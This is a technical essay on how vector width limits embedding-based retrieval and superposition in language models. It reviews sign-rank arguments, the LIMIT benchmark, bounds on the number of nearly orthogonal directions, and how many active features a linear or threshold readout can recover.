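*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) applies sign-rank to search engines that store one vector per document and return the documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query's vector. A language model's output layer scores next words in the same way, with the final state as the query. In a table with queries as rows, documents as columns and a plus for each relevant document, the vector width needed to rank all relevant documents first is either the table's sign-rank or one less. It can be one less because each query can have its own cut-off score in a ranking, while sign-rank fixes the cut-off at zero. Tables can have arbitrarily high sign-rank, so no fixed width works for every table.

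To find out how soon this happens, Weller and colleagues took a table in which every possible pair of documents is the answer to some query. They used no text and adjusted the vectors directly by gradient descent, which gives a model the best possible chance, and added documents until the optimisation failed. According to their appendix, it failed at 10 documents for d = 4, at 120 for d = 20 and at 626 for d = 45. Extending a cubic curve through these points gives limits of 4 million documents for d = 1,024 and 250 million for d = 4,096. They concluded that even the widest embeddings can't represent all combinations of documents on the scale of the web.

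The geometry doesn't support that extrapolation. The table of all pairs has a sign-rank of 5, however many documents there are. More generally, let r be the number of relevant documents per query (most papers write k). Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, pointed out that 2r dimensions are enough to rank any set of up to r documents first. Give each document its own number t and the vector (t, t², …, t²ʳ). For a query whose relevant documents have the numbers t₁ to tᵣ, consider

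p(t) = −(t − t₁)²(t − t₂)² … (t − tᵣ)²

This expression is 0 for the relevant documents and negative for all others. Multiplying it out gives a constant plus the dot product of the query vector and the document's vector, and the constant doesn't affect the ranking. For r = 1 and documents numbered 1, 2 and 3, the query vector (4, −1) gives scores of 3, 4 and 3, so document 2 ranks first.

The optimisation apparently failed so much earlier because of the training loss. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, repeated the experiment with the same loss, InfoNCE, and got similar results. InfoNCE compares each relevant document's score with the scores of all the others. When they switched to a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair separately, training succeeded in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of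 documents, so the cubic curve describes only one training method.

Five dimensions would still be useless in practice because the gaps between scores are too small. With 1,000 documents evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the formula for pairs can score a relevant document only about 4 × 10⁻¹² above an irrelevant one, far less than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit numbers. Wang's team also names limited precision as an obstacle.

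In the version they published in 2026, Weller and colleagues moved the sign-rank proof to an appendix and required a score gap instead. If all vectors have length 1 and each relevant document leads each irrelevant one by at least 2γ, the query vectors for different answer sets have to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives

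number of answer sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, d has to be at least 12 for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. No d is large enough for the last two cases, because the calculation assumes a gap of 0.2, which unit vectors can't provide for every set of that size. Wang and colleagues later derived the largest gap that unit vectors can provide for every set of r documents. With many documents, it is about 1/√r whatever the value of d, or 0.1 for sets of 100.

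Bangachev and colleagues found that the minimum width needed for the largest possible gap is proportional to r log(N/r), where N is the number of documents. A robust code for all sets of r documents therefore needs more width as the collection grows, but only logarithmically.

### The LIMIT dataset

Weller's team also turned the table of all pairs into text. Their dataset, LIMIT, contains 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and what they like, such as "Jon Durben likes Quokkas and Apples", and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Quokkas?". Exactly two people match each query, and all the matches come from the same group of 46 people. That group forms 1,035 possible pairs, so the 1,000 queries cover nearly all of them. A small version of the dataset contains only the descriptions of these 46 people.

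The scores below are recall, the percentage of matching documents that appear among the top results. The first six systems use a single vector per text. ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token, and BM25 matches keywords.

| System | Width | 50,000 documents, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
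| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| ModernColBERT | – | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | – | 93.6 | 97.8 |

These results are very poor for such an easy task. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly. BM25 does well because it matches exact words, and its score on the small version fell by 89% when the researchers replaced the things people like with synonyms.

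Scores rose with vector width, and Promptriever's recall on the small version went from 6.1% with only the first 32 numbers of each vector to 54.3% with all 4,096. But shortening the vectors harms any model that wasn't trained for it, so this is weak evidence that width itself limited the scores.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the failures have causes other than width. Free optimisation fitted the 46 documents into 12 dimensions. A text model trained on the test queries reached a recall of 85.5% in the top 2 with only 32 dimensions. Training on similar queries about other things barely helped, and recall in the top 10 was at most 2.8% at any width up to 1,024. The model could store the answers but didn't learn a rule that carried over to new queries. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, likewise argue that dimensionality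 alone can't explain the failures.

In the most direct test, *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (October 2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues kept a model's document vectors fixed and searched for the query vector that best separated each query's relevant documents from the rest. They used 20 datasets, including LIMIT. On nearly all of them, the vectors they found achieved a recall of 95% or more, even with DistilBERT, a small model with d = 768. The exception was a dataset with a median of 529 relevant documents per query. The vectors that trained models produced for new queries rarely reached 50% recall.

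On LIMIT, Wikum and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3 model (d = 2,560) learned the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the matches for new queries, although it had seen every matching document in training. A fine-tuned ModernColBERT found 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of fine-tuning might do better, but their results are strong evidence that the model had enough dimensions and that the difficulty was learning to map a query to the right vector.

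They also proved that such learning can be hard in principle. In an artificial task, a small network could answer every query perfectly, but any learner that sees only averages over the training data would need exponentially many averages to do better than chance. Under certain conditions, this result applies to the usual training on small batches. A learner that can inspect individual examples can solve the same task quickly with linear algebra.

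### Structured tables

The tables that come from language are far from random. One example is a table showing which words are "hotter than" others, for any number of words with different temperatures t. If word i has the row vector (1, −tᵢ) and word j has the column vector (tⱼ, 1), their dot product is tⱼ − tᵢ, which is positive exactly when word j is hotter. Two dimensions are therefore enough for the whole table, while a random table for 32,000 words would need at least 1,000.

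Repetition also keeps the sign-rank low, because words with identical rows can share a vector. In the lexicon of Mohammad and colleagues, about 3.5 million contrasting word pairs came from pairs of neighbouring categories in a thesaurus. A category in an ordered list has at most two neighbours. If each word belonged to only one category, each row in a table of these contrasts would mark at most two categories, and five dimensions would be enough to reproduce all 3.5 million pairs. The gaps would be tiny, but Bangachev and colleagues' results imply that a comfortable gap needs a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of categories.

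LIMIT is unusual even among search datasets. Weller and colleagues measured how much the answers to different queries overlap, and LIMIT scored 28.5 while four ordinary datasets scored between 0 and 0.6. They argue that ordinary datasets test very few of the possible queries, and that users can ask for unrelated documents in one query by using "or". This is a reasonable concern for search engines that must handle any request, but it applies less to everyday contrasts such as hot and cold, which follow a few shared scales.

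Hard tables don't have to be random. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs explicit families of queries and documents for which single vectors need exponential size, while several vectors per text need only polynomial size. Single-vector models did poorly on the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, and fine-tuning improved them only marginally. So some describable relations are too complex for one vector of practical width. Nobody has computed the sign-rank of the full set of relations that a language model tracks, and a low value would show only that the signs can be right for each relation taken separately. A model also has to recover from the same state how hot the soup is and how expensive it is.

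## How many nearly independent directions fit in a given width

A width of 4,096 has room for at most 4,096 orthogonal directions, but for far more if they may overlap slightly. The 4,096 axes, each a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, are orthogonal. The vector whose entries are all 1/64 also has length 1, and its cosine with every axis is 1/64, or about 0.016, so it interferes little with them. Changing the signs of some entries gives more vectors of this kind, and the rows of a Hadamard matrix supply the signs for 4,096 that are orthogonal to one another. Together with the axes, that makes 8,192 directions, twice the width, and the cosine between any two is at most 1/64 in absolute value.

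The coherence μ of a set of directions is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. Constructing a set of N directions with coherence μ proves that at least N fit at that coherence. Proving that no more than N fit requires an argument about all possible sets.

### The least possible overlap

In 1974, L. R. Welch published a lower limit on coherence. Alon's *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank* derives essentially the same limit from the n-by-n table of dot products of n unit vectors. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the trace (their sum) is n. The rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d, because each vector has only d numbers.

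A symmetric table like this has n eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. They add up to the trace, their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries, and the number of nonzero ones equals the rank. So at most d nonzero eigenvalues add up to n. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when d of them equal n/d, and that sum is d × (n/d)² = n²/d. The squared entries consist of n ones on the diagonal and n(n − 1) squared cosines, so the squared cosines add up to at least n²/d − n. Dividing by n(n − 1) gives their average, and the largest can't be below the average:

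μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, and directions spaced 120 degrees apart meet it exactly. It falls to 0.0156 for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions.

However many directions one adds, the bound never rises above 1/√d, which is 1/64 here. It therefore limits the number of directions only when μ is below 1/√d. In that range, rearranging it gives

n ≤ d(1 − μ²) / (1 − dμ²)

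If overlaps are limited to μ = 0.01, a width of 4,096 has room for at most 6,936 directions, less than twice the 4,096 that strict orthogonality allows.

Random directions come close to the minimum average overlap. Their mean squared cosine is 1/d, so a typical cosine in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.016 in size. *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (2024) shows that when d is only of the order of log n, where n is the number of directions, a constant fraction of all pairs, rather than just a few, must overlap by an amount of the order of 1/√d.

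The squared cosines also determine a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it gets. For unit vectors, capacity is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared cosines with all the directions, including its own. A feature orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, each of three directions 120 degrees apart has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and each of five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon has 2/5. Shi and colleagues explain that the capacities of all the features add up to at most d. A million features in 4,096 dimensions therefore have an average capacity of at most about 0.004.

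A feature with low capacity can still be readable. In an antipodal pair, each feature has a capacity of 1/2 whether the readout is linear or uses a ReLU, but the ReLU recovers rare features much more accurately.

### Random directions and exponential growth

Coin flips are enough to produce a large set of nearly orthogonal directions. Let each of the d entries of a vector be 1/√d or −1/√d with equal chance. The cosine of two such vectors is the number of positions where their signs agree, minus the number where they differ, divided by d. These counts are usually nearly equal when d is large. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of coin flips strays from its average, gives

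chance that |cosine| ≥ μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

A set of n vectors has fewer than n²/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair overlaps too much can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual pairs, which is less than n² exp(−dμ²/2). This is at most 1 when

n ≤ exp(dμ²/4)

So for any n up to this size, some outcome of the coin flips has no bad pair, which proves the set exists. For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 directions. Doubling the width squares the number, to about 784 million.

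Choosing the vectors one at a time improves the guarantee. Each chosen vector rules out the sign vectors that overlap it by μ or more, which are at most a share 2 exp(−dμ²/2) of all sign vectors. We can therefore keep choosing until we have at least ½ exp(dμ²/2) vectors, or about 392 million for d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1. At a fixed μ, the share that each vector rules out shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number that fit grows exponentially. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses random directions of this kind to show that exponential growth is possible even when a linear readout has to recover several features at once, as long as the number of features recovered at once stays fixed.

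The more general Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 guarantees that n points in any number of dimensions can be mapped into d dimensions with every squared distance preserved to within a fraction ε, if d is at least C ln(n)/ε². The constant C depends on the proof, and 8 is a common value. Applying the lemma to orthogonal vectors gives nearly orthogonal ones, but its guarantee is weak for this purpose because it must hold for every set of points. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calculates that it guarantees only 13 directions in 768 dimensions when cosines may reach about 1/3, whereas the coordinate axes alone give 768 directions with cosines of 0.

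### Upper limits

Comparing areas gives an upper limit on the number of directions. Each direction takes up two caps on the surface of a sphere, one at each end, and caps that belong to different directions must not overlap. Luisto finds that this allows up to 10¹³⁴ directions in 768 dimensions at μ = 0.1. But the same method allows about 10¹¹⁷ directions at μ = 0, where the true maximum is 768. The limit is this loose because the caps leave almost all of the sphere uncovered.

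Alon gets a much better limit by raising every entry of the table of dot products to a power. Squaring a cosine of 1/64 gives 1/4,096, while the 1s on the diagonal stay the same. The price is a higher rank. In two dimensions, for example, the squared dot product of a and b is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² = a₁²b₁² + 2a₁a₂b₁b₂ + a₂²b₂²

which is the dot product of (a₁², √2a₁a₂, a₂²) and (b₁², √2b₁b₂, b₂²). Squaring therefore turns vectors of two numbers into vectors of three, and vectors of d numbers into vectors of d(d + 1)/2. For d = 4,096 this is about 8.4 million. The Welch bound sets no limit on the original vectors when μ = 1/64, but applied to the squared table it gives a limit of about 16.8 million.

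Higher powers cover larger overlaps. By choosing the best power for each case, Alon proves that for μ below 1/2 and at least 1/√n,

n ≤ exp(C d μ² ln(1/μ))

for some constant C. The random construction has dμ² in its exponent too, so the two results match except for the constant and the factor ln(1/μ). Alon leaves open whether the logarithm can be removed when n is very large compared with 1/μ.

For vectors of signs, this is a classical and still active question about error-correcting codes. *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds* (2026) reports that two works of August 2026 slightly improved upper limits that had stood for nearly half a century. One of these works also improved the limit for directions in general, a result that *A Note on Sphere Packing Bounds for Tuple Lattice Sieving* (2026) attributes to OpenAI. Neither change matters much for nearly orthogonal directions.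 *Binary code rate bounds via classical–quantum channels* (2026) calculates a gain of order μ⁴ for small overlaps μ, compared with a limit of order μ² log(1/μ).

At the widths of real models, a planned arrangement can hold far more directions than random choice guarantees. Here is one for d = 4,096, which uses a standard method from coding theory:

1. Divide the 4,096 positions into 64 blocks of 64.
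2. Take a polynomial of degree at most 4 whose five coefficients come from a number system with 64 elements, in which one can add, multiply and divide. There are 64⁵, or about 1.07 billion, such polynomials.
3. Evaluate the polynomial at all 64 elements. Each value selects one of 64 orthogonal sign vectors of length 64, which fills one block.

Two different polynomials of degree at most 4 have equal values at at most four points. Their vectors therefore have at most four identical blocks. The other blocks contribute nothing to the dot product, so the cosine is at most 4/64 = 0.0625. The random construction guarantees only about 1,500 directions at that coherence, fewer than the number of axes.

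### An estimate for open models

In June 2026, Guha used formulas of this kind to estimate how many directions are available in each of the 45 open models in his table. The estimate depends on how much overlap a model tolerates, and Guha sets this threshold at the average cosine between two token embeddings plus two standard deviations. He reasons that most pairs of tokens are unrelated, so the bulk of the cosines shows how much incidental overlap the model tolerates. Related tokens, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", form a tail of higher cosines.

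The threshold is below 0.1 in 31 of the models and above 0.2 in the other 14, most of which are narrow. For Gemma 7B it is almost 1. Nearly all of the high-threshold models use the same table for embedding and unembedding. Guha concludes that these models' embeddings lack a nearly orthogonal structure and gives no estimate for them. That may be too pessimistic, because a part shared by all tokens can raise every cosine while using up only one dimension. If each token vector is 0.6 times a common direction plus 0.8 times a direction of its own, all the cosines are 0.36 even when the tokens' own directions are orthogonal.

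For Llama 2 7B, with d = 4,096 and a threshold of 0.0645, Guha makes three estimates:

- The Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula with C = 8 gives exp(4,096 × 0.0645²/8), or about 8 directions.
- Random vectors need a smaller constant. Guha generated 1,000 random sets for each of many combinations of n and d, kept the set with the lowest coherence, and found that C = 3.03 fits the results. This gives 277 directions.
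- For the last estimate, Guha adjusted the vectors by gradient descent to reduce their largest overlaps, using 2,000 to 32,000 vectors in 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The old formula fitted these results badly, with an average error of 975%.

Replacing n with n/d in the logarithm reduced the error to 7.9%. The new formula is

μ = √(C ln(n/d) / d), or equivalently n = d exp(dμ²/C)

with C = 1.293. The change makes sense, because d vectors in d dimensions can be orthogonal, and ln(n/d) is 0 when n = d. A version with four fitted constants reduced the error to 5.4%. It gives 39.9 million directions for Llama 2 7B, which Guha calls an upper bound.

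Guha argues that the first two estimates must be too low because the model has 32,000 tokens, and that training must therefore have packed the embeddings more tightly than chance would.

### Testing the estimate

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula gives a lower bound on how many nearly independent directions fit, so its low estimates do not conflict with the size of the vocabulary. A guarantee of at least eight directions is compatible with 32,000, just as it is compatible with the 4,096 perpendicular axes.

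The comparison with random vectors has a different problem, because the formulas describe the largest overlap in a set, whereas Guha's threshold describes a fairly typical one. The 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 7B form about 512 million pairs. If their cosines followed a normal curve, about 2.3% of the pairs, or 12 million, would exceed the threshold. The largest cosine is certainly higher still, because tokens such as "cat" and "cats" have much more similar embeddings than unrelated tokens do.

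A fair comparison uses the same measure for both:

| 32,000 vectors, d = 4,096 | Average plus two standard deviations | Largest cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random vectors | 0.031 | about 0.09 |
| Llama 2 7B token embeddings | 0.0645 | above 0.0645 |

The trained embeddings overlap about twice as much as random vectors by Guha's measure, so the data give no evidence that training packed them more efficiently than chance would. The threshold also can't limit the number of directions, because for random vectors it is 2/√d however many there are. A trillion random directions in 4,096 dimensions would still have a threshold of about 0.031.

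The figure of 40 million is not an upper bound, even for the largest overlap. At a coherence of 0.0625, slightly stricter than Llama's threshold, Guha's four-constant formula gives about 27 million directions, but the polynomial arrangement contains 1.07 billion. The formula describes what one optimisation method achieved with at most 32,000 vectors, so extending it to millions is risky. The one-constant version fits the same data almost as well but gives about 2.2 billion directions for Llama 2 7B, more than 50 times the 40 million figure.

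Guha acknowledges that the threshold is a rule of thumb, that the features inside a model may not follow the geometry of its token embeddings, and that the absolute estimates are unreliable. He considers comparisons between models more informative. But Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have a width of 8,192, and their estimates are 8 × 10¹⁵ and 44 million features. The difference comes entirely from their thresholds, 0.100 and 0.044. Llama 2 is unlikely to have room for almost 200 million times as many features as Llama 3.1, so the estimates are a poor basis for choosing a width.

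He also observes that wider models tend to have lower thresholds, and suggests that they may favour reliable readout over raw capacity. But random vectors would show the same trend, because 2/√d falls as d grows. The threshold is 1.4 times the random value for TinyLlama (d = 2,048), one of the narrower models in the sample, and 3.1 times for Llama 3.1 405B (d = 16,384), the widest, so the wider model has more overlap relative to random vectors.

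### Numerical precision

Geometry does not limit how much information a state can hold. If numbers had unlimited precision, even a width of 1 could store any number of features as successive digits. A temperature of 7 and a price of 3 would become 0.73, and each further feature would add another digit. Extracting an individual digit would require a nonlinear readout.

Real models round their numbers, and rounding limits how many states are distinct. If each of the d numbers lies between −R and R, and values must be at least δ apart to be distinguishable, then, as Shi and colleagues show,

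number of distinguishable states ≤ (1 + 2R/δ)ᵈ

With R = 1 and δ = 0.5, each number has five possible values, so two numbers have 25 combinations. If each number instead has 256 possible values, it holds 8 bits, and a state of width 4,096 holds 32,768 bits. Such a state could represent at most 32,768 on-or-off features if every combination of features can occur.

Sparsity greatly relaxes this limit. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes only about 1,470 bits, which would fit into 184 dimensions at 8 bits each. For sparse features, the amount of information is therefore a much weaker constraint than the need to read the features back with simple rules. The feature directions can also remain nearly orthogonal under coarse rounding. The random and polynomial constructions both use only the signs of their entries, so one bit per entry is enough to specify each direction.

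### Numbers for three widths

The table shows how many directions are guaranteed to fit. At a coherence of 0, these numbers are exact maxima. At other coherences, each number is the best result from the constructions above, and the true maximum may be much larger.

| Width d | Coherence 0 | Coherence 1/32 | Coherence 1/16 | Coherence 1/8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 34 million |
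| 4,096 | 4,096 | 262,144 | 1.07 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 34 billion | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁵⁵ |

The entry of 2,048 comes from combining the axes with a Hadamard table. The last entry in the bottom row comes from choosing random sign vectors one at a time, which gives more directions than the polynomial arrangement once dμ² is large enough. All these figures concern overlaps between pairs of directions, but the overlaps can add up when many features are active. At a coherence of 1/16, sixteen active features of strength 1 could together add a false signal of 1 to the readout of an absent feature.

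## Reading several meanings from one vector

A sentence about hot, expensive soup in a crowded restaurant activates several features at once. The state is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its strength, so the dot product of the state h with the direction of feature i is

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other active features j. The first term is the correct strength and the second is interference.

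The interference is at most kμ if at most k features are active, no strength exceeds 1, and no cosine exceeds μ in absolute value. It reaches kμ only if k features each contribute the maximum, μ, with the same sign. With d = 4,096 and a coherence μ of 1/16, ten active features could add a false signal of up to 0.625 to the readout of an absent feature.

Random directions usually produce much less interference, because some overlaps raise the reading and others lower it. The cosine of two random directions has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/d. The variances of k independent overlaps add up to k/d, so the typical interference is √(k/d), or 0.049 for k = 10 and d = 4,096.

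False signals can be much larger in the worst case than for random features, even with the same set of directions. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, ten active features picked at random typically give an absent feature a false signal of about 0.05, while the ten that overlap most with it give about 0.7. A single text also involves a million readouts, so some errors are much larger than typical. With ten random features active, the largest false signal is about 0.24, and about 43,000 readouts are off by more than 0.1, so the code works for an error tolerance of ε = 0.5 but not for ε = 0.1.

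### A guarantee for every combination

In February 2026, Garg and colleagues worked out how wide a state must be for one dot product per feature to recover that feature's strength to within ε, for every combination of up to k of n features with strengths between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, a width of order k² log n is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k) is necessary.

The proof that it is enough uses random sign vectors. If every cosine is below ε/k, then k active features can't add up to an error of ε. The coin-flip argument from the previous section shows that the coherence is below μ with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

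d = (2/μ²)(2 ln n + ln(1/δ))

Suppose there are a million features, ten of them active, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. Then μ has to be 0.5/10 = 0.05. The first factor is 800 and the second is 27.6 + 4.6 = 32.2, which gives about 25,800 dimensions, more than the width of Llama 3.1 405B. Having a thousand times as many features would add only about 11,000 dimensions, but doubling the number of active features, k, to 20 would quadruple the width to about 103,000.

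This guarantee is for random directions, and a planned arrangement needs far fewer dimensions. Limiting the polynomials from the previous section to degree 3 instead of 4 gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, directions in 4,096 dimensions, with a coherence of 3/64. Ten active features then cause an error of at most 30/64, or about 0.47, so 4,096 dimensions are enough for the same task.

### Why the square of k is hard to avoid

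The proof of the lower limit has to cover every possible choice of directions, including codes that read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Write the dot products of all n readout vectors with all n storage vectors in a table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the rank of the table is at most d. Suppose that d is too small. With n = 1,000,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.5, the argument goes as follows:

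1. Alon's bound holds for tables of this kind too. It implies that a table of low rank must have an off-diagonal entry larger than ε/k = 0.05. One such entry proves little, because a single interfering pair causes an error of only 0.05 or so.
2. The bound also applies to any smaller table made from some of the features, since its rank is no higher. Every group of n/(4k + 1), or about 24,400, features therefore contains an interfering pair.
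3. Draw a link between any two features that interfere. By Turán's theorem, the number of links is smallest when the features form separate clusters of about 41, with links between all members of a cluster. Each feature then has 40 links. A link may mean interference in only one direction, so the readouts have an average of at least 20 large entries each.
4. Some readout therefore has at least 20 large entries, and at least ten of them have the same sign. A text that activates exactly those ten features produces an error above 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which breaks the requirement.

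Step 1 alone would give a limit that grows with log n but not with k. The other steps turn one bad pair into k bad overlaps on the same readout. The constant in Alon's bound is unspecified, so the theorem shows how the necessary width grows but not its value for any particular k and n.

Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't remove the limit. Garg and colleagues prove the same bound for on-or-off features when the readout only has to distinguish a feature's presence from its absence. A ReLU never reverses the order of two dot products, so if it separates the two cases, a plain threshold would too. The bound is consistent with the antipodal pair, where the rule "hot if h is above 0.5" is also a threshold on one dot product.

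*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a ReLU readout with suitable biases can identify every set of up to k active features, given the features' directions and assuming each feature is either on or off. For each feature, add its k largest positive cosines with other features to the sizes of its k − 1 most negative ones. The readout can identify every such set if this total is below 1 for every feature, and otherwise it can't. The positive cosines determine the highest reading of an absent feature and the negative ones the lowest reading of an active feature, and the threshold has to fit between the two. The polynomial arrangement has no negative cosines, so its total is at most 3k/64, which is below 1 up to k = 21. In 4,096 dimensions, a threshold can therefore identify any 21 active features out of 16.8 million,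 though near that limit the gap between the readings of active and absent features is tiny.

### Typical combinations

Most texts don't contain the worst possible combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features first and then draws the directions at random. All n readouts are within ε of the correct values, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

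d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

For the numbers above, the formula gives about 1,530 dimensions instead of 25,800. It contains k rather than k² because independent overlaps partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √k. Solving for k at d = 4,096 gives a maximum of 26 active features, compared with three under the guarantee for every combination of random directions.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap for a ReLU readout of on-or-off features. If features are active independently and their directions are evenly spread, the readout succeeds with high probability for up to about d/log n active features. For arbitrary combinations of features, the limit is only of order √d.

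Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, locate the exact point at which random directions start to work for random sets of active features. When k is large and n much larger, every on-or-off decision is correct with high probability once the width exceeds

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

provided the threshold is well chosen. The second root accounts for the highest reading among the absent features and the first for the lowest among the active ones. The formula gives about 550 dimensions for k = 10 and n = 1,000,000, although ten is rather small for a limit of this kind.

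A linear readout can identify which features are active and still have a very low R², so the assessment of a code can depend on which of the two is measured. Shi and colleagues derive a bound for independent, equally common features: the average R² of any linear readout is at most the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.4%. Each feature is active so rarely that interference with a standard deviation of only 0.05 has far more variance than the feature itself. Yet with ten features active, a threshold of 0.5 is ten standard deviations above the usual reading of an absent feature, so the readout rarely mistakes an absent feature for an active one.

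In real text, some features often occur together, so the active features are neither random nor chosen by an adversary. Features that often occur together may have overlapping directions, which can help in familiar contexts, as with the words related to "Christmas". Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of the opposite case, where a model has to recover an unusual combination without help from the features that usually occur alongside. The estimates for typical combinations are probably closer to what a language model needs, but they don't cover unusual combinations if training has tied the directions to the usual ones.

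### Searching for a sparse explanation

When a dot product is used to read one feature, the other active features add noise. A more complex readout can identify those features and subtract their contributions. In the earlier example, temperature lies along (1, 0) and price along (0.6, 0.8), so the state (3, 0) gives readings of 3 for temperature and 1.8 for price. If the readout attributes the largest reading to temperature and subtracts 3 × (1, 0) from the state, the remainder is (0, 0), and the price reading falls to its correct value of 0.

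Basis pursuit, a method from compressed sensing (the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements), is more reliable. Among all combinations of feature strengths that produce the state exactly, it selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. In the triangular code for solid, liquid and gas, for example, the strengths (1, 1, 0), (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (2, 2, 1) all produce the state for ice in water. If strengths can't be negative, (1, 1, 0) has the smallest sum, so basis pursuit correctly selects it.

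Basis pursuit recovers every combination of k features exactly from a width of order k log(n/k) if the directions are suitable, and choosing them at random can produce suitable ones. The near-quadratic growth with k therefore comes from the linear readout, since the state contains enough information at a much smaller width. For nonnegative strengths and typical combinations, Li and colleagues cite a width of about 2k ln(n/k), which is 230 for the running example.

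| Directions and readout | Combinations of ten features | Approximate width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, dot product within 0.5 | Every one | 25,800 is enough |
| Polynomial arrangement, dot product within 0.5 | Every one | 4,096 is enough |
| Random, dot product within 0.5 | One fixed in advance | 1,530 is enough |
| Random, best threshold | Typical ones | 550 |
| Random, basis pursuit | Typical ones, nonnegative | 230 |

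One layer of a network takes dot products, adds biases and applies a fixed nonlinear function, so it can carry out the first four readouts but not the fifth. It also has only as many readouts as neurons. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer therefore can't extract millions of features individually, even if each is easy to read.

Over many rounds, basis pursuit estimates the strengths, compares the state they would produce with the actual state, and corrects the estimates. Several layers in sequence can imitate a fixed number of these rounds. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can implement such algorithms. A model could therefore use features that no linear probe can read, but the proof is not evidence that trained models do.

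### Storing along one direction, reading along another

A linear readout can also recover price without interference from temperature by using the vector (0, 1.25) instead of the price direction. Garg and colleagues call the vector that stores a feature its representation vector, a, and the vector that reads it its probe vector, b. Interference depends on the dot product of one feature's probe vector with another feature's representation vector, not on the overlap between the two representation vectors.

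The two kinds of vector can differ surprisingly much. Start with nearly orthogonal unit vectors cᵢ and add two directions p and q, orthogonal to each other and to all the rest. A slightly simplified version of a construction by Garg and colleagues then sets

aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q

Any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probe vectors, while a feature's representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only 0.1. But bᵢ · aⱼ equals cᵢ · cⱼ, so every reading is as accurate as before. This takes two extra dimensions. Large cosines between the representation vectors for hot, expensive and crowded would therefore not prove that a model confuses them.

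This freedom depends on the lengths of the vectors, which are √10 here. Garg and colleagues show that if all representation and probe vectors have lengths close to 1 and the errors are small, each feature's two vectors must point in almost the same direction and different features must be nearly orthogonal. Separate probe vectors can't remove all interference when there are more features than dimensions, because the lower limit of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k) applies even when they are used.

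### Hot and cold among ten other contrasts

Suppose a model stores temperature on a signed axis, with hot at +1 and cold at −1, and ten other contrasts are active at full strength in the same state. With random axes and d = 4,096, hot reads as 1 ± 0.05 and cold as −1 ± 0.05, so confusing them is practically impossible. In the worst case at a coherence of 1/16, hot could read as low as 0.375, which still has the right sign, but lukewarm, with a true value of 0, could read as high as 0.625.

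As the embedding dimension shrinks, interference corrupts intermediate values first. If "slightly warm" is 0.3, its sign is safe in typical contexts at d = 4,096, because interference would have to be six times its usual size to flip it. At d = 640, the width of Gemma 3 270M, the typical interference is 0.125, and slightly warm soup would be read as slightly cool in about 0.8% of cases.

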